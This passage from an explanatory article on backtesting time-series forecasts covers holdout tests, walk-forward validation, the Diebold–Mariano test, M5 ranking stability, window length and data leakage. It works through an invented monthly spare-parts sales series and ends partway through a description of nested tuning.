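# Backtesting time-ordered forecasts: holdout tests, cross-validation and the choice of test period

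## What a backtest measures

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data to estimate how large the method's errors will be on future data. The analyst hides part of the record, fits a model to another part, forecasts the hidden values and measures the errors. Retailers backtest their demand forecasts, and economists, power companies, traders and weather services test their own forecasts in much the same way.

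The same model can get quite different backtest results on the same series, depending on how the analyst splits the data. A holdout test sets aside the most recent data and fits the model on everything earlier. Walk-forward validation repeats this test at several dates, always fitting on the past and testing on what came next. Cross-validation, the usual method outside forecasting, divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn, so some of its models train on data from after the period they forecast. The result also depends on which years serve as the test and on how many models the analyst tried before reporting one.

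A backtest hides some data from the model because a model's fit to its own training data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces this observation to Larson, who noted in the early 1930s that scoring an algorithm on the data used to train it gives an overoptimistic result.

The analyst wants to know the expected loss, on future data, of the model that will go into use. That model normally trains on all the data now available, which leaves nothing to test it on. A backtest therefore scores models of the same kind, fitted on less data, in its place. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, points out that the smaller the training set is relative to the full sample, the less the tested model resembles the deployed one.

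### A series of 120 months

This example uses an invented series of 120 observations, a wholesaler's monthly sales of a spare part, in units, from January 2016 to December 2025. Because the series is invented, we know the rule behind it exactly: each month's sales equal 40, plus 0.8 times the previous month's sales, plus an independent, normally distributed shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6. Sales under this rule have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. Sales in the last four months were 211, 214, 209 and 206.

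The *forecast origin* is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, and the forecast may use only information available by then. The *horizon* is the number of time steps from the origin to the period being forecast. If the origin is the end of December 2025, a forecast for January 2026 has a horizon of one month and a forecast for March 2026 has a horizon of three months.

A *loss* function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. If the forecast for January sales is 206 and actual sales are 201, the absolute error is 5 and the squared error is 25. A miss of 10 would double the absolute error and quadruple the squared error, so squared error suits a business for which one large miss does more harm than two misses half that size.

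The forecast of 206 repeats the last observed value. This is the *naive forecast*, the usual benchmark, and it is harder to beat than it looks. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that no method can do better in expectation for a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable shock. It lists stock prices and wind speeds among the series that come close to a random walk. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several companies did not improve on the naive forecast.

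*Autocorrelation* measures how strongly a series resembles its own past. The coefficient at lag k compares each observation with the one k months earlier. It is the sum of the products of their deviations from the series mean, divided by the sum of all squared deviations. In the sales series, the true value is 0.8 at a lag of one month and falls to 0.07 at twelve. Knowing that November was a good month therefore helps a lot in predicting December but hardly at all in predicting the following November.

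The forecast horizon matters because the best method can change with it. At one month ahead, the naive forecast has an expected squared error of 40, while a forecast that always gives the long-run average of 200 has one of 100. At three months the two are almost level (98 against 100), and at twelve months the naive forecast's error is 186 while the other's is still 100. Backtesting at the wrong horizon can therefore lead to choosing the wrong method. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) advises evaluating methods in the situations for which people will use them, which includes using the same horizon.

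A series is *stationary* if its mean, variance and dependence over time do not change. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, contrasts Google's share price, whose level shifted during 2015, with the daily changes in that price, which looked much the same throughout the year. The sales series is stationary because the rule never changes. If a competitor had opened in 2021 and reduced average sales to 170, the series would not be stationary, and errors from 2018 would be weaker evidence about errors in 2026.

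### The table behind the series

Most splitting methods began with data in rows, where each row is a separate case such as a patient or a house. A time series has to take that form first. The analyst chooses a number of lags, and each row then holds one month's sales as the target and the sales of the preceding months as inputs. With twelve lags, the sales series looks like this:

| Row | Target month | Target | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | … | Lag 12 |
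|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2017 | 203 | 207 | 201 | … | 194 |
| 2 | February 2017 | 198 | 203 | 207 | … | 199 |
| 3 | March 2017 | 195 | 198 | 203 | … | 197 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 107 | November 2025 | 209 | 214 | 211 | … | 202 |
| 108 | December 2025 | 206 | 209 | 214 | … | 205 |

The table has 108 rows because the twelve months of 2016 lack a full set of earlier values and can serve only as inputs. For a horizon of three months, the inputs would start at lag 3 and the table would lose two more rows.

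Any regression method, such as a linear model, a random forest or a neural network, can now learn from the table. Hewamalage and colleagues use "auto-regression" for any regression, linear or not, of a series on its own lags. They note that a "global" model uses the same layout, with rows from many series stacked.

A splitting method assigns each row to the training set or the test set, or leaves it out. But the rows overlap. Row 107 covers the thirteen months from November 2024 to November 2025, and row 108 covers December 2024 to December 2025, so they share twelve of their thirteen values. The target in row 107, 209, is an input in row 108.

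### The estimate and the truth

Write L for the true expected loss of the model fitted on all 120 months, and L-hat for the estimate of it that a backtest yields. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, takes L to be the expected error on future data that nobody has yet observed. The usual textbook definition, which averages over fresh draws from one fixed distribution, does not fit data that depend on their past and may change their behaviour. To get L-hat, Schnaubelt averages the loss within each test set and then averages over the k splits:

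L-hat = (1/k) × (mean loss on test set 1 + … + mean loss on test set k)

The *bias* of a backtest is the mean of L-hat minus L over many histories generated by the same rule, each with its own backtest. The estimate is pessimistic if the bias is positive and optimistic if it is negative. The *variance* measures the spread of L-hat across those histories. Only one real history exists, so researchers simulate many. In each of 1,000 replications, Schnaubelt gave each validation method the first 80 percent of the data, used the last 20 percent to measure L, and recorded L-hat minus L.

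For the sales series, some of this can be calculated by hand. A linear regression on twelve lags has thirteen coefficients, including the constant. By a standard approximation, its expected squared error one month ahead is about 36 × (1 + 13/n), where 36 is the variance of the shocks and n is the number of training rows. With all 108 rows, that gives L ≈ 40.3. The naive forecast, which has no coefficients to estimate, does just as well. If the analyst holds back the last 24 months for testing, 84 rows remain and the expected error rises to about 41.6, so the backtest overstates L by a little over 1 on average.

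Arlot and Celisse show that, for independent data, the expected value of L-hat depends only on the size of the training sets. The bias is therefore the loss at the smaller training size minus the loss at the full size. This makes L-hat pessimistic whenever more data improve the method, which is usual but not guaranteed. One exception they name is one-nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the answer of the most similar training case.

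The estimate's spread is a larger problem than its bias. An average of 24 monthly squared errors from the sales regression has a standard deviation of about 12, roughly ten times the bias, so one backtest could easily return 30 or 53 for a model whose true figure is 40. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) also finds more spread than bias in independent data. A linear model trained on 90 rows had a true mean absolute error of 0.851. Repeated splits into 80 training and 10 test rows gave 0.859 on average, a difference that was negligible compared with the variation in the estimate.

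Analysts also tend to understate this spread. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021, *Cross-validation*) computed ordinary 90 percent confidence intervals from cross-validation errors in a simulation with 90 independent observations and 1,000 input variables. The intervals missed the true error 31 percent of the time instead of the expected 10 percent. Each observation is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different parts of the data are correlated, and the ordinary formula ignores that correlation.

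The same paper also proves that, for ordinary linear regression on independent data, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on many hypothetical training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model that was fitted to the data. The proof does not cover time series, but it is a reason to read L-hat as an estimate of how well a fitting procedure performs at a given sample size, and to be wary of treating it as a measurement of one finished model.

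### Stating accuracy and choosing a model

People run backtests to measure how accurate a model is or to choose between models, and a backtest can do one well and the other badly. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, gives the example of a company deciding whether to buy a forecasting tool. The company needs to know how accurate the tool is, because the tool's value to the business depends on its accuracy. An analyst choosing between two models only needs to know which is better.

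Bias in L-hat does direct harm when the estimate is used to state a model's accuracy. If L-hat is 30 and the later loss is 40, the wholesaler will hold too little safety stock. A bias common to all candidates hardly matters when choosing a model, because adding 5 to every model's estimated loss leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when the bias differs between models, for instance when a flexible model gains more than a simple one from information it should not have had.

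Much of the variance also cancels when a backtest compares two forecasts. Suppose one is the naive forecast and the other uses the true rule, 40 plus 0.8 times the last value. Their expected squared errors one month ahead are 40 and 36. Over 24 test months, the estimates of these errors have standard deviations of about 12 and 10, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of only about 3.3, because a month with a large shock hurts both forecasts. The backtest will still sometimes favour the worse forecast, but far less often than it would if the two estimates were independent.

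Wager demonstrates this with independent data. He fitted random forests and boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, to 1,600 simulated observations and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The forests were clearly more accurate. The two methods' cross-validation errors looked almost the same when plotted separately, but within each repetition the forests consistently had the lower error.

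His theorem assumes that the models learn fairly slowly as data accumulate and that some learn better than others. Similar models are harder to tell apart. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), standard cross-validation has difficulty distinguishing the best parametric model from a slightly overfitted version of it, and the chance of a wrong choice may not shrink to zero as the sample grows. On the sales data, a regression with one lag and a regression with two would be such a pair. Choosing the wrong one would do little harm, since one useless coefficient adds only about 0.3 to the expected squared error.

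Schnaubelt calls for an error estimate with low bias when assessing a model and low variance when selecting one. For selection, Arlot and Celisse more precisely require that the estimated difference between two good models have the right sign as often as possible. The best method for one purpose may therefore not be the best for the other. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a single split that set aside whole series was among the worst at estimating error and the best at picking the model.

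### K-fold cross-validation and its assumption

K-fold cross-validation is the standard backtest for independent data. If the 108 rows were unrelated customers, an analyst might shuffle them and split them into nine parts of twelve. The analyst fits the model on eight parts (96 rows), records its loss on the ninth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. L-hat is the average of the nine losses.

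Nine-fold cross-validation is appealing because it tests on every row, trains each model on eight ninths of the data, and works with almost any algorithm, since it needs no formula for how the algorithm errs. But the held-out rows must be a fair substitute for new data. Arlot and Celisse state this condition as two assumptions, that all observations follow the same distribution and that the training and test samples are independent, and add that both can sometimes be relaxed.

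Time-ordered data violate the independence assumption. In the sales series, neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.8 and neighbouring rows overlap almost entirely, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test rows into the training set. Whether the other assumption also fails depends on the series. It holds for the sales data, but would fail if the competitor had opened in 2021.

An obvious remedy is to train every model only on rows from before its test rows, as a real forecaster must. Li shows that the share of the data in the smallest training set and the share ever used for testing can then add up to at most 1. An analyst who wants at least 84 of the 108 rows in every training set can therefore test on at most 24. Nine-fold cross-validation trains on 96 rows and tests on all 108, but only because the model tested on the earliest rows is trained entirely on later ones.

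## Testing on the most recent period

The simplest backtest that respects time order is a single holdout. Given T observations, the analyst chooses a fraction f, fits the model on the first (1 − f)T of them and tests it on the last fT. With the 120 months of sales and f = 0.2, the training data run to December 2023 and the test period covers the 24 months of 2024 and 2025. After the test, the analyst refits the model on all 120 months and uses it to forecast 2026. Schnaubelt calls this scheme last-block validation. The calculations below assume the analyst fixed the split point before seeing any results.

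The analyst can forecast the 24 test months in two ways. The first is to keep the coefficients fixed but feed in each month's actual sales as they arrive, which gives 24 errors at a horizon of one month. The holdout figures in the previous section were calculated this way. The second is to make all the forecasts at the end of December 2023, which gives a single error at each horizon from one month to 24. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that averaging over a long horizon mixes very different forecasts. In the sales series, even a forecaster who knew the true rule would have an expected squared error of 36 at one month and almost 100 at 24 months. The average over the test period would be 93, which is of little use to a wholesaler who reorders every month.

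### Why the latest months, and what they cost

Testing on the end of the series keeps every training observation earlier than every test observation, so the model cannot use later data to predict earlier outcomes. Competition organisers like this design because entrants cannot train on outcomes they have not seen.

The latest months are also closest to the conditions in which the model will be used, which matters when the series is not stationary. When the process is changing gradually, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend putting the test set at the end of the series, because the last observations may already reflect the change. But if an abrupt change comes after the last observation, no split of the data will reveal it.

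The main drawback is that the tested model is fitted without the newest data, which are often the most useful. Suppose the competitor from the earlier example had opened in January 2024. The tested model would have been fitted entirely to sales at the old level, while the refitted model would have 24 months of data at the new level. The holdout test would probably overstate the refitted model's error.

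A longer test period overstates the deployed model's expected squared error by more, but gives a less variable estimate. For the regression on twelve lags, extending the test period from 24 months to 48 raises the overstatement from about 1.2 to 3.5 and reduces the estimate's standard deviation from about 12 to about 9. The longer test is better here, but only because the sales series is stationary. If the rule generating the sales were drifting, the extra 24 months would be less representative of the future because they are older, and leaving them out of the training data would do more harm to the model.

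A holdout also has only one split point and may cover only one set of business conditions. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the errors may reflect a pattern specific to that period and may not apply to other periods, such as Christmas sales. Walk-forward validation repeats the test from several origins to reduce this problem.

### How precise is the average loss?

The result of a holdout test is the mean of n losses. If the losses are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n. But losses in neighbouring months are often similar, which makes the mean less precise than this formula implies.

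The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Among n losses there are n variances, each equal to σ², and n − k pairs that lie k months apart. Each pair counts twice and has covariance σ²ρ(k), where ρ(k) is the autocorrelation of the losses at lag k. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean loss) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × sum over k of (1 − k/n) × ρ(k)]

With first-order autocorrelation, the correlation is ρ at one month, ρ² at two months, ρ³ at three and so on. For large n the factor (1 − k/n) hardly matters, and the powers of ρ add up to ρ/(1 − ρ). The bracket then becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The mean is as precise as a mean of this many independent losses:

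effective n = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With n = 24 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 24 × 0.5/1.5 = 8, close to the 8.5 obtained by keeping the factor (1 − k/n). For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean is about 0.76 for absolute errors and 1.41 for squared errors. With an intermediate ratio of 1, the standard error is 1/√8 of the mean, or 35 percent, compared with 20 percent under the formula for independent losses. If the mean loss is 40, a range of two standard errors either side runs from about 12 to 68, whereas ignoring the autocorrelation would give 24 to 56.

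Overlap between forecasts is one source of autocorrelation. A three-month forecast for March and one for April are both made before the shocks of February and March, so their errors tend to be similar even if the model is perfect. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that this overlap also makes its own measures of forecast stability noisier. With the true sales rule, 24 squared errors at a three-month horizon carry about as much information as 12 independent ones.

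Errors are also autocorrelated when a forecast ignores something predictable. If the forecast is always 200, its errors persist for as long as the swings in sales do, and 24 squared errors provide only as much information as about five independent ones.

The adjustment is sometimes small. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to 61 weather forecasts. At a lead time of 35 days, the errors of successive forecasts had a correlation of only 0.08, so the formula above gives about 52 effective forecasts.

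### The Diebold–Mariano test

The same reasoning applies to a comparison of two forecasts. For each test month, the analyst subtracts the second forecast's loss from the first's to get the loss differential, d. If the forecasts are equally accurate, d has an expected value of zero. The test that Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995 divides the mean of d by its autocorrelation-adjusted standard error:

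DM = mean of d / √(V/n), where V = c(0) + 2 × [c(1) + … + c(h − 1)]

Here h is the horizon, c(0) is the sample variance of d and c(k) is its sample autocovariance at lag k. The sum stops at lag h − 1 because the errors of optimal h-step forecasts do not overlap beyond that lag. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level.

In small samples the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

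√([n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n)

and taking critical values from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 24 forecasts the multiplier is 0.98 at a one-month horizon, 0.90 at three months and 0.52 at twelve, and the critical value is 2.07. The correction remains in use for larger samples: *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies it to 204–208 observations when comparing machine-learning forecasts with those from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to slack in the economy.

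The test has little power when the holdout is short. One month ahead, the expected squared errors of the naive forecast and the true sales rule differ by 4, but one month's loss differential has a standard deviation of about 25. Over 24 months, the estimated standard error of the mean differential is therefore about 5, and a typical test statistic is 0.8. The typical statistic would reach 2 only with about 150 test months, more than the whole series. A result of "no significant difference" from two years of monthly data is weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

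The test works with almost any loss function, and the forecast errors may be biased, non-normal and correlated with each other. However, the loss differential must be stationary and only weakly autocorrelated. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that as the autocorrelation gets stronger, the test first loses its ability to detect real differences, and beyond a certain point it rejects equal accuracy even when the forecasts are equally good.

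Simple benchmarks often have persistent errors, which can hide a difference in accuracy. Coroneo and Iacone compared a one-lag regression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 percent and with a rolling average. The benchmarks were less accurate at short horizons, but their errors were so persistent that the test did not reject equal accuracy. A good forecast's advantage can therefore be less likely to reach statistical significance against a poor benchmark than against a nearly equal rival.

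The assumption of a constant mean can also fail, for example if one forecast is better in calm years and the other in turbulent ones. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the usual formula then counts the shift in the mean as noise, which inflates the standard error, so the test finds a difference in accuracy too rarely. Their version measures the noise around a local average. It still compares only average accuracy within the test period, and the result may differ in another period.

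At long horizons, the variance estimate V can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. In simulations reported in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017), the estimate was negative about 20 percent of the time with 16 forecasts at a six-step horizon, and over 40 percent of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this automatically rejects equal accuracy. For multi-step forecasts, an earlier test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate cannot be negative, performed better in the 2017 simulations.

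Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected to the common use of the test to compare models. He wrote that it was meant for comparing forecasts, and that simpler and more compelling methods exist for comparing models on the full sample. For example, whether the true sales rule includes sales from two months ago is a question about a model. All 108 rows are relevant to it, so a holdout that tests on only 24 of them wastes information.

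In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Diebold's article, Hansen and Timmermann accept that the test is weak for questions about a model's parameters, but they defend holdouts for judging how well a model forecasts. A larger model can be closer to the truth and still forecast worse, they argue, because it has more coefficients to estimate. They add that out-of-sample comparisons can show when a method worked and when it failed. Their argument is the stronger one for the wholesaler, who needs good forecasts more than a correct account of the sales process.

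### Many series, one window

An analyst with many series can collect thousands of losses from a short test period. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared forecasting methods on the monthly transactions of a marketplace for technical services. On the market total, with 126 losses, no method was significantly better than the company's existing one under the corrected Diebold–Mariano test. On individual customers, with 66,068 losses, 19 methods were significantly better. Part of this increase was real, because the methods' accuracy differed more on the customers' erratic series than on the smooth total.

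But those 66,068 losses were far from independent, since one shock to demand can affect thousands of customers in the same month. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the loss differentials across customers within each month and reran the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better. If the differences between methods had been smaller, they could have lost significance in the second test.

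The M5 forecasting competition had even more series and a single test window. Entrants forecast daily unit sales at ten Walmart stores for the final 28 days. The data had 30,490 series for individual items in individual stores, or 42,840 once the organisers added totals by product group, store and state. For the official score, the organisers scaled each series' squared errors by its past day-to-day changes and weighted the series by sales value.

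In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) tested how stable the resulting ranking was by ranking the top 50 methods on the first 14 days and again on the last 14. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.14 on the official score and between −0.20 and 0.10 on eight other error measures, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation.

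These figures probably understate how stable the ranking is. The first half tests forecasts up to 14 days ahead and the second half tests longer ones, so a method could change rank because it suits one horizon better. The 50 methods also qualified by their score over all 28 days, so a method with a poor first half could get in only with a good second half, which by itself lowers the correlation.

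Another of their experiments helps separate these effects. They split the series at random into two halves, scored the methods on each half over the same 28 days, and averaged the results over 76 splits. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.56 among the same top 50 methods, so selection cannot account for all of the instability over time. Among the top five it was only 0.29, so the order of the leading entries is doubtful even within the original window.

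The totals caused much of the instability. For individual items in individual stores, official scores for the first and last 14 days had a correlation of 0.74, which suggests that the difference in horizon was not the main problem. The official score weighted all twelve aggregation levels equally, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 item-store series together, and having so many series helped less than one might expect.

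A ranking that depends on a few totals also changes easily. The entries that finished second and fifth had multiplied their forecasts by a constant. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave every method the best multiplier for the test period, the new ranking for total sales had a correlation of only 0.62 with the old one, compared with 0.98 for the individual item series.

They conclude that broad findings from M5, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, are likely to hold, but that fine distinctions in the ranking are less reliable. They suggest that averaging over a longer period might stabilise the ranking, but did not test this.

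## Walk-forward validation

Walk-forward validation repeats the holdout test from several forecast origins. The analyst chooses a first origin, a horizon of h periods and a step of s periods, and then:

1. fits the model on the data up to the origin;
2. forecasts the next h periods and stores the forecasts;
3. compares the forecasts with the outcomes and records the losses;
4. moves the origin forward by s periods, so that some of the test data join the training data;
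5. repeats steps 1 to 4 until fewer than h observations remain after the origin;
6. averages the recorded losses.

For the 120 months of sales, a first origin at month 60, a horizon of 12 and a step of 12 give five test blocks, one for each year from 2021 to 2025. The last column of the table shows the earlier approximation, 36 × (1 + 13/n), for the regression on twelve lags, where n is the number of training rows.

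| Origin | Training months | Training rows | Test block | Expected squared error, one month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 60 | 48 | 2021 | 45.8 |
| December 2021 | 72 | 60 | 2022 | 43.8 |
| December 2022 | 84 | 72 | 2023 | 42.5 |
| December 2023 | 96 | 84 | 2024 | 41.6 |
| December 2024 | 108 | 96 | 2025 | 40.9 |

### Thin early folds

The expected errors of the five folds average 42.9, while the final model, fitted on all 108 rows, has an expected error of 40.3. Walk-forward validation therefore overestimates the error by 2.6, and the first fold accounts for two fifths of that. Starting the tests at month 84 would halve this bias but cut the test data from 60 months to 36. Hewamalage and colleagues regard the small training sets of early folds as a problem mainly for short series.

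This bias also affects comparisons between models. When the series is short, walk-forward validation favours simple models, because a model with many coefficients suffers more from a small training set. A regression on one lag has only two coefficients. When both models are fitted to the same rows, its advantage over the twelve-lag regression averages 5.8 across the five folds, but would be only 3.7 with all 108 rows.

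If the series is not stationary, early folds also test the model under older conditions, which may have been easier or harder to forecast than the coming year's. If they were easier, the estimate can be optimistic despite the smaller training sets.

### Origins, overlap and averages

Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed how researchers and forecasting software ran such tests. He concluded that, for a single series, moving the forecast origin, re-estimating the coefficients and using several test periods all make the test more efficient and reliable. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, his requirements include enough forecasts at each horizon and a result that does not depend on one phase of the business cycle.

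The five yearly blocks cover five different years but supply only five forecasts at each horizon. The average of five one-month-ahead squared errors has an expected value of 43 and a standard deviation of about 27, which is too large for the average to be useful. Every one-month forecast is also for a January and every twelve-month forecast is for a December, so in a seasonal series the analyst could not separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the calendar month.

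Moving the origin one month at a time solves the calendar problem and gives 49 forecasts at each horizon. The test blocks overlap, so the errors are correlated. With the true sales rule, the 49 squared errors at twelve months ahead carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, which is still more than twice what the yearly steps provide.

Overlapping blocks also give some months more weight than others. In the rolling-origin scheme that Schnaubelt studied, each model forecasts all the data after its origin. With the same five origins, the test sets last 60, 48, 36, 24 and 12 months. Averaging within each set and then across sets gives 2025 about 46 percent of the weight and 2021 only 4 percent. Schnaubelt sees this as an advantage because the latest data may best represent the future. He also sees a drawback, because some forecasts for the latest months come from a model trained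 only on very early data.

The analyst can also average the losses separately for each horizon or each origin. An average over all twelve horizons can lead the analyst to choose the wrong method. On the sales series it would be 138 for the naive forecast and 100 for a constant forecast of 200, even though the naive forecast is much better one month ahead. In *Sliding simulation* (1990), Makridakis chose a method for each horizon according to its out-of-sample accuracy. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest, this approach beat the best competing method by a large margin. Averages by origin show whether one bad year produced most of the loss.

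Repeated holdout draws the origins at random. On the sales series, the analyst might draw an origin between months 72 and 108, fit the model on the preceding 72 months, test it on the following 12, and repeat this ten times. The origins fall at different times of year, and all the training sets are the same size. But some months may appear in several test blocks and others in none, and another random draw would give a different estimate. With a series this short, the analyst could use all 37 possible origins instead, given enough computing time.

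### How often to refit

The origin can move more often than the model is refitted. Tashman distinguished *updating*, which feeds new observations into a fitted model, from *recalibrating*, which re-estimates its coefficients. If the analyst updates the sales regression every month and recalibrates it every December, five fitted models produce 60 one-month-ahead errors. The average of these errors has a standard deviation of about 8, compared with 27 for the average of the five January errors.

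Refitting less often may reduce accuracy only slightly. Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020), in *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, predicted daily arrivals at two London emergency departments over a test period of 730 days. They refitted their models at intervals ranging from one day to the full 730. At St Mary's Hospital, the average error of a linear regression rose from 14.27 patients a day with daily refitting to 14.60 when the model was fitted only once. The error rose more for random forests at Charing Cross Hospital, from 10.93 to 11.51.

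*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that periodic retraining was at least as accurate as continuous retraining and took much less computing time. Refitting may still be useful when a series' behaviour is changing. The best refitting schedule for a backtest is the one the business will follow, because a test with daily refitting would not measure the accuracy of a model that is refitted once a year.

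### Growing and rolling windows

The table above uses a growing window. A rolling window of 60 months would drop the oldest year each time the origin moved forward a year, so every model would train on 48 rows and have an expected error of 45.8. If the deployed model will also train on the latest 60 months, this estimate is unbiased as long as the series is stationary. If the deployed model will train on all 120 months, the estimate is too high by more than 5.

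A rolling window helps when old data would make the forecasts worse. Suppose the competitor had opened in January 2021. At the December 2024 origin, a growing window would contain 60 months at the old sales level and 48 at the new one, while a 60-month rolling window would contain only 12 at the old level. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice of window matters little for exponential smoothing, which already gives distant observations little weight. They also describe a compromise for short series, in which the window grows at first and then rolls.

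Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, studied how to choose the window length when a regression's coefficients change over time. In one of their models, the coefficients follow a random walk. If the forecaster keeps the latest share w of the T observations, the expected squared error exceeds the variance of the shocks by approximately

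(σ²K/T) × (μ²w/3 + 1/w)

Here σ² is the variance of the shocks, K is the number of coefficients and μ measures how fast they drift. The first term is the error from using outdated data, and the second is the error from estimating the coefficients from few observations. The best share of the sample to use is √3/μ, or the whole sample if √3/μ exceeds 1.

Under a simpler sales rule, sales equal a level that moves each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25, plus independent shocks with a standard deviation of 6. Then μ is 120 × 0.25/6 = 5, and the best window is 35 percent of the sample, or 42 months. Using this window instead of all the data reduces the expected squared error only slightly, from 38.8 to 37.7.

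The forecaster does not know μ, so Hirano and Wright examined a method that chooses the window by its forecasting record. It reserves the end of the sample, the last 10 percent in their simulations. For each candidate start date, it walks forward through the reserved data, refitting at each origin on all the data from the start date to that origin. It then picks the start date with the smallest total squared error. In the sales example, this would mean using 12 test months to detect differences of about 1 in expected squared error, so the choice is bound to be noisy.

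Hirano and Wright therefore proposed a variant that averages the candidate start dates, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. For a random walk with μ = 5, the variant reduced the average excess error from 8.5 to 6.3, in units scaled by the sample size. But when the coefficients changed only once, three quarters of the way through the sample, it raised the excess error from 10.3 to 16.9, because averaging pulled the start date back towards the middle of the sample.

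In forecasts of 210 quarterly US economic series with one-lag regressions, choosing the window by the ordinary method raised the root mean squared error by 1.7 percent on average compared with using the full sample, while the averaging variant lowered it by 0.5 percent. Keeping all the data is a reasonable default unless there is clear evidence of a change.

### How an ordered test can still leak

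Later information can leak into the training data when the analyst prepares it, even if all the training rows come before the test rows.

Smoothing can easily leak future data into a model's inputs by accident. Suppose the analyst replaces each month's sales with the average of the previous, current and following months, and uses these smoothed values as inputs. The smoothed value for December includes January's sales, which the model is supposed to forecast. A regression of sales on the previous month's smoothed value would have an expected squared error of about 20. No real forecast could have an expected squared error below 36, because the shocks have a variance of 36 and nobody can predict them. An average of the latest three months would avoid the leak.

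Decomposing the whole series into trend, season and remainder before splitting it can leak information in the same way. Scaling usually does less damage. Subtracting the ten-year mean and dividing by the ten-year standard deviation would not change the forecasts of an ordinary linear regression, once they are converted back to the original units, but it could change those of a neural network or a regression that penalises large coefficients.

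*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on fault detection in bearings, adds filling in missing values and selecting features to the list of risky steps. The remedy is to fit every such step on the training data alone. In walk-forward validation, that means repeating the fitting at each origin, which Hewamalage and colleagues warn can take a lot of computation for features that summarise a whole series.

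Data can also arrive too late to use. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs summarise the whole current day. It can't be run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five would get each forecast on the day it covers. If the wholesaler's December figure arrived only at the end of January, a forecast made at the end of December would have to start from November's sales. Even with the true rule, the expected squared error for January would rise from 36 to 59. To reproduce this delay, the backtest needs a one-month gap between the latest input and the origin.

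A similar problem occurs when each training row's target covers several months of outcomes. With a twelve-month target, a row whose inputs end in June 2020 has outcomes running to June 2021. At the December 2020 origin, half of those outcomes are still in the future, so the row does not belong in the training set. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that building these input-output sequences before splitting the data can cause leakage in tests of neural networks.

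Revised figures are harder to spot because the dates look correct. Suppose the wholesaler first recorded December sales of 212 and later corrected this to 206 after returns. A backtest run on today's database would use 206, which no forecaster had in December. Hirano and Wright avoided this problem for one measure of US inflation by using data as they stood at each date. For core inflation they had to use revised data, because nobody published that measure before 1996.

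The choice of series can also depend on later events. In a test on US shares, Schnaubelt drew 250 companies at random from the S&P 500 members on the first day of each sample. Drawing from today's members would have excluded companies that later failed or shrank. The wholesaler would make the same mistake by testing only on parts that are still selling well in 2025.

When a model is trained on many series, information can also leak from one series to another. If one series ends in 2020 and another in 2022, a split at the same position in each could put the 2020 pandemic in the first series' test data and the second's training data. Hewamalage and colleagues note that companies' series usually share the same dates, but those in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions did not. Information can also leak through pretrained models, because their training data may extend past the forecast origin.

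### Separating tuning from testing

Most machine-learning methods have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the number of lags or the depth of a decision tree. If the analyst tries ten settings on the five test blocks and reports the lowest average loss, that figure is optimistic, because the best setting probably did well partly by chance. The analyst has used the test blocks to choose the model, even though every training set came before its test set.

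A nested procedure avoids this by running a second walk-forward test inside each training set:

1. Choose an outer origin, and set aside the block after it.
2. Run walk-forward validation for every candidate setting, using only data up to the outer origin.
3. Pick the setting with the lowest average loss, and refit the model with it on all the data up to the outer origin.
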